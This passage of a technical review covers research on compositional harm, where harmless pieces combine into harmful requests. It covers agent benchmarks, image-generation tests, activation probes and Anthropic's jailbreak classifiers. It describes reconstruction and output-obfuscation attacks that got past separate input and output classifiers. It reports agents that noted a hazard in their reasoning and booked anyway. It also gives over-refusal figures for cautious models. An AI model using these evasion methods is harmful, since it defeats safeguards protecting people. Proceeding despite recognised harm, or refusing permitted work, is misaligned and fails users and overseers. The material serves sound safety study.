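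More reasoning also helped GPT-oss-120b, especially on long inputs. At 64,000 tokens, its combined safety ratio rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without filler, the ratio rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and barely changed at high.

A direct reminder improved safety even more. When a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives the model) told the models to consider whether the combined information could be harmful, the average safety ratio rose from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. These large gains from a single instruction suggest that the models could recognise the harm but did not routinely check for it. With the reminder, GPT-5.2 completely refused 13.3% of harmless but sensitive queries, up from 2.3%, while GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer than before. The trade-off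 was worse for safety training, which the researchers tested on a small reasoning model using two methods. SafePATH raised the model's combined ratio from 34% to 82%, and STAR-1 raised it to 55%. But the share of harmless prompts that the model refused in a standard test rose from under 2% to 41% with SafePATH and 36% with STAR-1.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that read both images and text, uses a scoring scheme that would resolve more of this ambiguity. Each response gets two independent judgements: whether it shows awareness of the specific hazard, and whether it withholds help. A response that recognises the hazard but helps anyway is labelled "informed compliance". One that refuses without showing awareness of the hazard is a "blind refusal", which the safety ratio would count as a success.

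### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Zhao and colleagues found clusters at two positions in the input, which indicated that recognition of harm and refusal can also be separate in a model's activations. Clusters only show a correlation, so the researchers also intervened on the model. They computed a "harmfulness direction", the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, and a "refusal direction" in the same way from refused and accepted ones. Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless instruction could make a model refuse it.

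To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, they asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm. They worded the question so that the answer would be an accepting word, such as "Certainly", for a harmful instruction and "No" for a harmless one. Adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changes the model's assessment of the instruction, while the refusal direction mostly makes words of refusal more likely.

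Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, while prompts that used persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal itself. The three models tested have 7 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in certain layers of models from five families. Nobody seems to have measured these signals on divided requests, so it is unclear which failure they produce. The reasoning of GPT-oss-20b suggests that at low effort the model mostly fails to register the harm, as with persuasion.

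Reasoning models can also fail between the reasoning and the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal refusal score as models reasoned about harmful requests. The score dropped abruptly at the very end of the reasoning in poorly aligned models, but dropped little or not at all in better-aligned ones. The same drop could occur inside a model that notices the harm but still complies, with a warning.

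*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines why a model might detect that something is wrong and still not refuse. The study used OLMo-3-7B, an open model. It swapped activations between matched requests within a "moral subspace", a set of directions that separate morally loaded texts from neutral ones, and measured how far the swap shifted the model's tendency to refuse and its moral judgement. As the swap widened from one direction to 16, the share of the full effect that carried over to moral judgement rose from 0.05 to 0.66. For refusal, the share reached 0.27 at three directions and then stayed between 0.22 and 0.24, roughly the same as with a single harm direction.

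Refusal in this model thus seems to depend on a narrow harm signal that uses little of the model's moral information. If so, when a prompt combines concepts and no part of it raises that signal, the model might classify the whole prompt as wrong when asked but still answer it.

This is an inference, and the result does not clearly generalise to other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on the moral subspace about as broadly as judgement did (0.85 against 0.79). The result for Qwen2.5-7B was unresolved, and the evidence for GPT-oss-20b is only correlational. Even for OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson reports a confidence interval for the contrast that includes zero, with 42 pairs of requests. OLMo-3 is also an unusual model to generalise from, since it refused only about 17% of requests with the most harmful intent.

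GPT-oss-20b is more directly relevant, because the breakdown above comes from its reasoning. Inserting arguments into that reasoning made it refuse all seven harmless requests and comply with six of ten harmful ones. The samples are tiny, but the results fit the finding that more reasoning effort changes the outcome.

### Harm between screens

AdvBench requests are plainly harmful once their pieces are put together, and an independent check found that 161 of the 300 divided versions had at least one piece with a cue that something was wrong. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of tasks built without such cues. It tests computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer for someone by reading the screen, clicking and typing.

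In one task, a colleague emails the agent asking it to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. According to Mei's client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The request is legitimate and every page is accurate, but the booking could hurt her.

The formal condition covers an instruction I and the screens o₁ to oₙ that the agent sees:

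harm(I) = false

harm(oᵢ) = false for every i

harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

An action counts as harmful here if a careful human reader would judge it harmful to the person it is for. The harm is compositional, but it comes from combining facts on screens instead of concepts in a prompt. Human annotators who saw single pages flagged 2 of 144 from harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from harmless ones, so the pages seem innocent in isolation.

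The benchmark has 600 scenarios, each in five versions. In the main version, the agent must infer the harm from the screens. In the benign twin, one fact is changed (the water is at 32 °C) so that the same booking is safe. Three explicit controls state the hazard in one sentence and differ only in where it appears: in the user's instruction, in the colleague's email, or in the instruction as a quotation from the colleague. Server logs record what the agent booked, so the results do not depend on a language model's judgement.

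| Model and reasoning setting | Harmful action, hazard only on screens | Harmful action, hazard stated by user | Benign twin completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 78.0% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K3, maximum | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
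| GPT-6.1-sol, low | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0.2% | 0.0% | 41.8% |

The models in the first five rows finish almost all harmless bookings and decline most harmful ones when the user states the hazard, but they often miss the hazard when they have to piece it together themselves. Reasoning helped every model tested with and without it, and roughly halved the harmful rate for Qwen3.8-Max. The proprietary models hardly ever took the harmful action, partly because of caution that also stopped them from completing some harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, stopped on about a fifth of the benign twins. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort had a harmful rate of 0.2%, mainly because it rarely finished anything.

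Zhou and colleagues then asked several of the open and API models about the same pages outside the task. With reasoning, the models answered that the booking should stop in 90 to 97% of harmful tasks, against 9 to 15% of benign twins. They gave this answer for 81 to 89% of the harmful bookings they had made themselves. One build of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had written the conflict into its reasoning before confirming the booking in 81 to 87% of its harmful runs. This looks like a pure case of recognising harm and proceeding.

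The set-up may partly explain this result. Most agents received emails and records only as screenshots, and they kept just the current screen and the two before it, without their own earlier reasoning. A fact from the email could therefore have dropped out of the input by the final click, leaving the agent like a filter without memory. In the separate questioning, the model had all the relevant pages at once.

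The results partly support this explanation. With reasoning enabled, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took the harmful action in 56 to 60% of runs when the fact about the person was in the email, and in 39% when it was in the booking site's record, nearer the last step. But 39% is still high, so lost evidence cannot be the whole explanation.

It may also help explain why where a warning appeared mattered so much. Without reasoning, the same model made the harmful booking in 58% of runs when the colleague's email stated the hazard, 14% when the user quoted the colleague's sentence, and 8% when the user stated the hazard directly. Whether the warning was in the instruction mattered much more than who gave it.

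The agents also neglected non-safety limits that they had only read on a screen, and did so somewhat more often than with safety limits. For 47 of the rules, the researchers replaced the safety limit with a budget or entitlement limit of the same form. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke these limits in 100% of runs without reasoning and 93% with it, compared with 82% and 53% for the safety limits. A general instruction to check the screen for anything unsafe lowered the harmful rate from 78% to 56% without reasoning and from 50% to 28% with it, a smaller effect than the reminder had in the long-context study.

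### From constructed tasks to real misuse

The long-context study estimates how often a model complies with a divided request. The risk of misuse also depends on how often people send such requests and how much the answers help them. The study measures neither and contains no records of real misuse.

How much the answer helps the user is especially doubtful, because many of the inputs already contain much of the substance of a full answer and a compliant model mostly organises it. As with mosaic attacks, someone without that knowledge could not have written the pieces. This also affects the comparison with the control, where the input contains only the request and the model would have to provide the knowledge itself. Models may treat summarising a text as less serious than writing dangerous instructions from scratch, and part of the gap could come from that difference rather than from the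 need for inference. The test with harmless goals does not rule this out.

Other features of the study's design could make the real rates higher or lower. A language model divided the requests according to three fixed patterns, and the filler came from unrelated books, unlike the files that an office assistant would search. A determined attacker could also revise a failed attempt, which the study did not allow. But Fu and colleagues did not test filters or monitors placed around the model. A completed harmful answer is explicit even if the request was not, so a classifier that checks the response as the model writes it might stop many of these attacks.

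SEAM has no attacker and its users mean well, so its rates are evidence about accidents in delegated work. That evidence is limited to generated tasks in English, on websites the researchers hosted. SEAM is also relevant to misuse because it shows that models can miss a harmful combination even when nobody has disguised anything.

The results for the hazard stated in one sentence may be the most relevant to short combined-concept prompts. Like such a prompt, that sentence puts individually harmless facts side by side, and the general-purpose open and API models went ahead in only 1 to 22% of runs. Adjacent facts are evidently much easier to combine than distant ones. But the sentence is phrased as a note of caution, which marks the facts as important, and a malicious user would leave the caution out.

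## Harmless images, words and concepts that become harmful in pairs

To measure what a combination adds, researchers have to change one part and keep the other the same. This is difficult within a sentence, because replacing a concept often changes the grammar and tone too. It is easier with models that accept images, because the picture and the text are separate inputs and a researcher can swap the picture without changing the question.

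In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) built 117 matched pairs of picture-question combinations to test vision-language models, which read pictures as well as text. In 57 pairs, the picture stays the same and one item in the question changes, such as whether someone may stand behind or beyond a railing. In the other 60, the question stays the same and the picture changes, such as from a dish that is safe for a guest with a peanut allergy to one that is not. Two annotators agreed that every picture and every question was harmless alone. Three open models then judged whether each combination was safe. Of the 60 pairs in which the picture changes, the models judged both combinations correctly in 25, 15 and 25, compared with about 15 expected from random guessing.

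On *JOINTMMSAFE*, a benchmark of picture-and-text combinations, models were over 90% accurate when the picture or the text gave a clear signal by itself, but consistently less accurate when they had to combine the two.

### TwoHamsters

TwoHamsters, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in April 2026, tests systems that draw pictures from text. Let F(x) = 1 if an ideal judge would call x safe and 0 if not, and let G(V) be the picture that a system draws from a set of concepts V = {v₁, …, vₙ}. A compositional violation then requires

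F(vᵢ) = 1 for every i, and F(G(V)) = 0

Nearly all of the benchmark uses pairs, 51 in total, in six categories: hate speech and discrimination (14 pairs), violence and physical harm (12), regulated goods and activities (9), public crises (8), sexual content (5) and harassment (3). One of the milder pairs is a car and a wine bottle, which together can suggest drunk driving. The paper reports 20,073 prompts, although the groups it lists add up to 19,573. Of these, 5,851 are for a harmful pair, 11,702 are for a single concept, and the rest are for harmless combinations or changes to existing pictures.

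A purpose-built image classifier counted a picture as a violation only if it was unsafe and contained both concepts. The classifier's scores correlated well with human ratings on pictures from the benchmark (r = 0.83), but only moderately on new combinations of concepts (r = 0.49). The benchmark also appears to have no harmless pictures that contain both concepts, such as a wine bottle among the groceries in a car, so the classifier may have learned to label almost any picture with both concepts as unsafe.

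### Does following instructions better increase exposure?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models become more vulnerable to these violations as they get better at following instructions. Their defence rates are converted to violation rates in the table.

| System | Both concepts drawn | Violations, all harmful prompts | Violations when both were drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 41.5% | 85.3% |
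| SDXL | 76.8% | 71.6% | 93.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-image-2, from text | 87.8% | 84.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-image-2, merging two pictures | 86.5% | 66.8% | 77.2% |
| GPT-image-2, adding to a picture | 41.2% | 30.1% | 73.1% |

The violation rate over all prompts is the product of the other two columns. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it is 0.486 × 0.853 = 0.415. Much of the claimed effect therefore comes from how often a model draws both concepts, because a model that can't put both in one picture can't draw the harmful combination. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 had drawn both concepts as often as FLUX.1 and nothing else had changed, its violation rate would have been 85%, which accounts for 43 of the 57 percentage points between the two models.

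The last column also rises with drawing ability. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the better measure of safety because it excludes failures to draw, but it also excludes refusals. A system that refused nine of ten harmful requests and drew the tenth would have a violation rate of 100%, the same as a system that drew all ten. A system can lower its rate only by drawing both concepts in a harmless arrangement, which a model that draws poorly may do by accident.

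FLUX.1's violation rate of 98% is partly a result of how the prompts were selected. The researchers screened the prompts with FLUX.1 itself and kept only those for which its picture showed the intended concepts. Annotators then checked that the prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures had done so. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how FLUX.1 would handle unscreened prompts.

GPT-image-2 drew both concepts about equally often from a text prompt and from two pictures that it had to merge, but its violation rate was 17 points lower when merging. Violation rates can therefore differ even when drawing ability is about the same. The results support a narrower claim than the paper's: a system with no working check on combinations produces more harmful ones as it gets better at drawing.

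### Filters for harmful combinations

The same study tested existing filters on harmful pictures from FLUX.1 and a much smaller number of safe ones. It does not report false positive rates, but readers can calculate them from the catch rates, accuracy and precision it gives.

| Filter | What it checks | Harmful samples caught | Safe samples flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Picture | 0% | 0% |
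| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21% | about 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 47% | about 1% |
| Q16 | Picture | 53% | about 1% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83% | about 35% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92% | about 35% |

The prompt filter caught more harmful samples than any other single filter, but a service could hardly use a filter that blocks a third of harmless requests. Even so, it clearly distinguished harmful from safe prompts, which is surprising if the harm is invisible in the text. This may be because the wording reveals more than the pair of concepts alone would. A language model wrote the prompts under instructions to bring out the harm through the way the concepts interact.

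Training on these pictures raised the MultiHeaded filter's catch rate from 21% to 91% on pairs that appeared in the training data, and to 68% on new pairs. The catch rate of PerspectiveVision, another picture filter, rose from 25% to 85% and 70%, respectively. Both filters therefore caught about three times as many new pairs as before training, though the paper's abstract calls this a failure against unseen combinations. False alarms may be the bigger problem, because MultiHeaded's F1 score of 58% on new pairs implies that only half of its flags were correct.

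Removing certain concepts from the generator is a less precise option. On ten pairs, the most effective of nine removal methods lowered SDXL's violation rate from 77% to 55%, but it also lowered SDXL's success rate at drawing unrelated concepts from 89% to 71%.

### Four cells from one harmful pair

TwoHamsters measures how often a pair leads to a violation, but not how much of a model's reaction comes from the pair and how much from one of its members. The design in *Compositional Unalignment* can separate these effects. It takes 167 items from SIUO, a public benchmark in which a harmless picture and a harmless question become harmful together, and crosses each original picture and question with benign substitutes.

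The table gives an invented example. H marks a critical half, which is harmless alone but contributes to the pair's harm, and B marks a benign substitute. The first letter refers to the picture.

| Cell | Picture | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | A pond with cracked ice | Can the children skate here? | Warn or decline |
| HB | A pond with cracked ice | How many trees are there? | Answer |
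| BH | A supervised ice rink | Can the children skate here? | Answer |
| BB | A supervised ice rink | How many trees are there? | Answer |

Models without extra safety training did badly on the original SIUO items, which are all HH. The researchers therefore trained two open models on 1,420 examples from 710 ordinary photographs. Each photograph appeared once with a critical question and a refusal, and once with a benign question and a helpful answer. They compared this training with their own scaled-down reproduction of Pragma-VL, a reinforcement learning method that needs more resources.

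| Model | Training | Safe responses on SIUO | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,420 examples | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pragma-VL, two versions | 59.9 and 61.1% | 41.0 and 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,420 examples | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pragma-VL, two versions | 64.3 and 68.9% | 23.4 and 25.0% |

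The refusal figures are upper limits, because the test looks for set phrases that can also occur in helpful answers.

The models may have made these large safety gains without learning to combine picture and question. The training data covered only HH and HB. In those examples, every critical question led to a refusal and every benign question to an answer, so a model could get them all right without using the picture. Such a model would also do well on SIUO if the critical questions there have a similar style. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, found a comparable problem in seven tasks that combine images and text. In many cases, removing every interaction between picture and text from a model's predictions lowered accuracy little or not at all.

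Refusal rates for BH would show whether the model relies on the question alone, because such a model would refuse BH as well as HH. *Compositional Unalignment* states that the trained model refuses HH and answers the other three combinations, but it does not give separate refusal rates for each combination.

### The interaction contrast

Let R be some measure of a model's tendency to refuse, and let r be its value when both halves are benign. Write τ for the effect of the critical picture, ρ for the effect of the critical question, and ξ for whatever the two add together:

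BB = r

HB = r + τ

BH = r + ρ

HH = r + τ + ρ + ξ

If the question is benign, replacing the benign picture with the critical one changes R by HB − BB = τ. If the question is critical, the same replacement changes R by HH − BH = τ + ξ. Subtracting the first change from the second leaves

ξ = (HH − BH) − (HB − BB) = HH − HB − BH + BB

which is the interaction defined earlier, with a picture and a question as the two concepts.

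Suppose that a model refuses 60% of HH inputs, 20% of HB, 15% of BH and 5% of BB. These rates are invented for illustration. They give

0.60 − 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30

The critical picture alone adds 0.15 to the base refusal rate of 0.05, and the critical question alone adds 0.10. Without an interaction, the refusal rate for HH would be 0.30. The interaction adds another 0.30, which brings the rate to 0.60.

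The contrast also removes some nuisance effects. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching an unrelated picture to a request shifts a model's refusal threshold by an amount that depends on irrelevant properties of the file. The four-cell design pairs each picture with both questions, so any shift the picture causes cancels out if it is the same for both.

However, the size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. In the invented example, the critical picture multiplies the refusal rate by 4 and the critical question multiplies it by 3. HH is exactly 12 times BB, so there is no interaction if the effects are expected to multiply. But on the odds scale (refusals divided by non-refusals), HH is about 1.8 times what the separate effects predict. *Compositional Unalignment* bases its contrast on log-probabilities instead of refusal rates. Its R is the average log-probability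 of several refusal openings minus that of several compliant openings, so its ξ is in log units.

### What the activations contain

The researchers also looked for a direction in the trained Qwen model's activations that could serve as a linear probe to separate HH from the other three cells. They tried nine standard methods, fitting each on half of the items and testing it on the other half. The AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Deleting most of these directions from the activations barely changed how often the model responded safely. As in the work of Zhao and colleagues, recognising harm and refusing appear to be partly separate.

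An AUC of 1.00 sounds like proof that the model represents the harmful combination. The researchers warn that their basic comparison only shows that a direction contains the compositional signal, without isolating it. The reason is in how they averaged the cells. Each item supplied one HH input, two HB, two BH and one BB. If the effects add up in the activations as they do in R, the average of the five inputs other than HH is

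r + (2τ + 2ρ)/5

and subtracting this from HH leaves

ξ + (3/5)(τ + ρ)

The comparison therefore includes three-fifths of each half's separate effect. With the invented refusal rates, it comes to 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45, so a third of the apparent signal comes from the separate effects rather than the combination. The paper defines a direction that removes these effects by applying the four-cell contrast to the activations. Its table of detection results doesn't include that direction, so it is unclear how well the isolated signal detects harm.

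Even ξ may reflect how well a question fits its picture rather than harm. SIUO's questions were written for their pictures, whereas the benign questions are generic and a substitute picture may have nothing to do with the original question. HH may therefore be the only cell in which a specific question fits its picture. A model that registered only this fit would produce an interaction, and a detector built on it would flag harmless questions that suit their pictures equally well. The invented skating item avoids this problem because its question suits the rink as well as the pond.

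The matched pairs of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also avoid it, but their results are weaker. They scored inputs along a direction fitted to the correct labels, using the activations at the last position of the input. From the layer at which that position begins to determine the answer, the scores predicted the model's own judgement with an AUC of 0.94 or higher. For the correct labels on the image pairs, the AUC levelled off at 0.75 to 0.82. A probe of this kind therefore mostly reflects the model's judgement, including its mistakes. The two studies used different models and read the activations in different places, so the closer matching of the pairs may only partly explain the lower figure.

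### From pictures to text-only prompts

The four-cell contrast also works with text alone. For "child" and "betting", the four prompts could ask how to get a child to place a bet, an adult to place a bet, a child to play chess and an adult to play chess. The rest of the sentence stays almost the same, so the comparison is nearly as well controlled as with an image. The contrast is harder to build for the rhyme that casts a classmate as a pig, because the harm depends on the role each concept plays and a version with neither concept has no obvious wording. Using several substitutes for each concept would reduce the influence of any one choice. The number of cells doubles with each added concept, so three concepts need eight cells and four need 16.

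Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues swapped activations between the two inputs of a pair and recorded the first layer at which a swap at the last position moved the verdict at least halfway. In the three models, this was layer 45, 19 and 26 when the wording changed, and layer 44, 18 and 26 when the picture changed. If the combined signal appears at similar layers in text-only prompts, a probe for those prompts might do best in the middle or later layers, but every input in the experiment included a picture.

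The violation and refusal rates from TwoHamsters do not show how well a system recognises harmful requests, because the benchmark tests whether it draws a harmful scene. *Compositional Unalignment* cites evidence that models that answer questions about pictures often fail to apply refusals learned from text when the harm is in an image. The same model might therefore handle a combination better if all of it were in words. In the paper's main experiment, which tests how easily safety training can be undone, weakening protection against combined harm also weakened protection against openly harmful text, which suggests that the two are connected.

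The harms differ too. Of the 710 photographs in the training set, 76% illustrate dangerous behaviour, typically a risk that the user has overlooked, such as cracked ice. A model trained on these photographs may not have learned to recognise a request for help in getting a child to bet, where the user has not overlooked anything.

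## Anthropic's classifiers that read prompt and response together

A prompt and its response can also be harmful only in combination. Suppose a prompt gives a classmate a nickname and asks for jokes about whoever has it. The jokes mention only the nickname, and they would be harmless if it belonged to a cartoon character. A classifier that receives only the response can't distinguish between the two cases. Anthropic relied on such a classifier in its first generation of safeguards against jailbreaks and replaced it after testers found ways around it.

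### Separate classifiers for prompts and responses

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with. The rules for chemistry, for example, allow explanations of household chemicals but not help with purifying restricted ones. A language model wrote examples of both allowed and forbidden prompts and responses, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks for variety. They then trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier read the prompt, and the output classifier read the response as the model wrote it, estimating at every token whether the whole response would be harmful.

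In automated tests with jailbreaks held out from training, the model refused over 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The researchers had anticipated coded answers. They trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, because the output classifier could not interpret a coded answer without the prompt. This worked only if the input classifier recognised what the user was asking for.

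Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past separate input and output classifiers. A reconstruction attack splits a harmful request into harmless-looking segments within one prompt, and the model reassembles them. An output obfuscation attack makes the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that no one could understand it without seeing the prompt. An attacker who uses both can get the request past the input classifier and the answer past the output classifier.

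### How the exchange classifier works

The replacement is a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt:

1. The user sends a prompt, and the classifier scores it before the model answers, just as the old input classifier did.
2. The model writes a batch of tokens. The classifier scores the exchange again, this time with both the prompt and everything written so far as its input.
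3. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the response. Otherwise, the model writes another batch and the classifier scores the exchange again.

The classifier stores its computations for text it has already read, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch. Cunningham and colleagues used their input classifier unchanged, with no special training, because it also worked well on exchanges.

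This design should help against reconstruction attacks because the model has to reassemble a divided request to answer it. Before the response begins, the classifier would have to join the pieces itself. Once the model starts writing, its text often contains the reassembled request, so a small classifier can use what a more capable model has already inferred. The rewriting guardrail that Broomfield and colleagues tested gets similar evidence earlier, by having a model restate the input before the protected model answers.

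However, the classifier may be detecting the disguise more than the harm. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the reassembled text often resembles a cipher, which their input classifiers had already learned to block. A combined-concept prompt written in plain sentences would not contain this clue. Reading the whole exchange could still help if the classifier missed the harm in the prompt. For example, a request for help in getting a child to bet might produce what looks like an ordinary beginner's guide to betting. The guide alone would pass, but reading it with the prompt gives the classifier a second chance to detect that it is meant for a child.

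The output classifier has to stop a harmful response early enough, because a system cannot take back text that the user has already received. Sharma and colleagues discovered this when a software error in their tests let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. The error made it seem that one participant had found a jailbreak that worked on every question.

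### Did reading the whole exchange help?

To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers, who try to break a system to test it. They had to find a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many marking criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

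Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries to the system with the exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by a little more than half. Four of the 13 attacks succeeded on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the red-teamers' estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier succeeded on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

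These counts are too small to establish that the exchange classifier was better. If the two systems were equally weak, the chance that any given finding would fall on the exchange classifier would equal its share of the queries:

226 / (695 + 226) = 0.245

If the two systems were equally weak, the chances that none, one or two of the 15 findings would come from the exchange classifier are 0.015, 0.071 and 0.163. These add up to 0.25, so a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in four. The exact 95% confidence interval is also wide, and the exchange classifier's true rate could be anywhere from about a twentieth of the old system's rate to about twice it. Even this calculation assumes the findings are independent, although a red-teamer who has found one successful attack can often adapt it into another.

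The systems also protected different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But the exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the old output classifier was a smaller internal model. The larger model made the new system about 50% more expensive to run, and some of any improvement could have come from using a stronger model on the responses rather than from letting it read the prompt too. Testing an output-only classifier of the same size would have separated the two explanations.

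None of the results measures reconstruction attacks separately, because the counts combine every technique that red-teamers tried. The paper presents the benefit against reconstruction attacks as a hypothesis. A direct test would send both systems the same divided harmful requests, along with harmless requests divided in the same way, and compare catch rates at equal false positive rates. The red-teaming also provides little evidence about combined-concept prompts in plain language, because the target questions were about openly dangerous subjects and the red-teamers' difficulty was in disguising them.

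### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

The next version used a cascade to reduce computation. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Because the small classifier never refuses anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users.

The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

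1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

or less than half the cost of running the large classifier on everything. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier, but not all of this came from the cascade. The newer large classifier alone, with its more efficient software, was already three times cheaper.

Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. However, experts working outside the bounty programme did find attacks that worked across the questions, using automated tools and considerable effort. If a bounty programme doesn't turn up such an attack, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

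A cascade can catch only what its first stage escalates. If the small classifier relies on single suspicious fragments, it will let through a prompt whose concepts are harmful only together, and the larger classifier will never read it, even if it would have detected the combination. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that the small classifier would flag the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples. That threshold could be too high to flag harmful prompts unlike those examples.

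*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade with two thresholds on a probe's score. The probe classifies cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model classifies those in between. Widening the gap between the thresholds takes more compute but leaves fewer decisions to the probe.

### Training a probe when the meaning changes later

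Anthropic's final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe uses activations that the protected model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. For example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

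Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, but the probe must score every token, which complicates training. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about how betting odds work. One continues as a maths lesson, and the other turns to getting a child to place bets. With an ordinary loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce), the shared opening counts as harmless in the first conversation and harmful in the second. The probe therefore learns to give the opening about a 0.5 probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is.

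The researchers solved this by giving some tokens more weight in the loss than others. Let zₜ be the probe's score at token t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens and not yet converted into a probability. The weight of token t is

exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

where the sum runs over all the scored positions s in the exchange. Suppose that in the harmful conversation the score is −4 during the opening and +3 once the child comes in. Each later position then has e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of an opening position. The probe can score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, provided that it gives a high score once the later context makes the conversation harmful.

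The same weighting has a different effect in the maths lesson, where if the probe wrongly gives one passage a score of +3 and everything else −4, that passage dominates the loss and training pushes the probe hard to correct that score. This suits a system in which a single flag stops the response. Averaging over 16 tokens also keeps one odd token from triggering a flag. Each technique improved the probe when used alone, and the combination worked best.

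The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. When the probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, slightly more than with the separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two detectors' scores gave the best results while keeping to a fixed refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. In Karne's experiment, by contrast, flagging whatever either of two monitors flagged never beat the best single monitor at the same false positive rate.

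Two differences may explain the contrast. An average uses the strength of each score, so two moderate scores can together trigger a flag, whereas Karne's rule required at least one monitor's score to be high enough by itself. The probe and the classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixture using the test data, which favours the combination, but an equal average did nearly as well.

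Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a general-audience summary of the research, claims that internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than a model's final output. That may be true of many jailbreaks, but Karne found that softer wording alone could make a request appear less harmful in a model's internal representations. The probe's success on red-teaming data therefore doesn't guarantee that it will catch harmful combinations of innocent-sounding concepts.

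### The final system

In the final system, the probe follows every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming and found one high-risk vulnerability. It took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions.

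The table compares the four systems. Computing cost is relative to the system with separate classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
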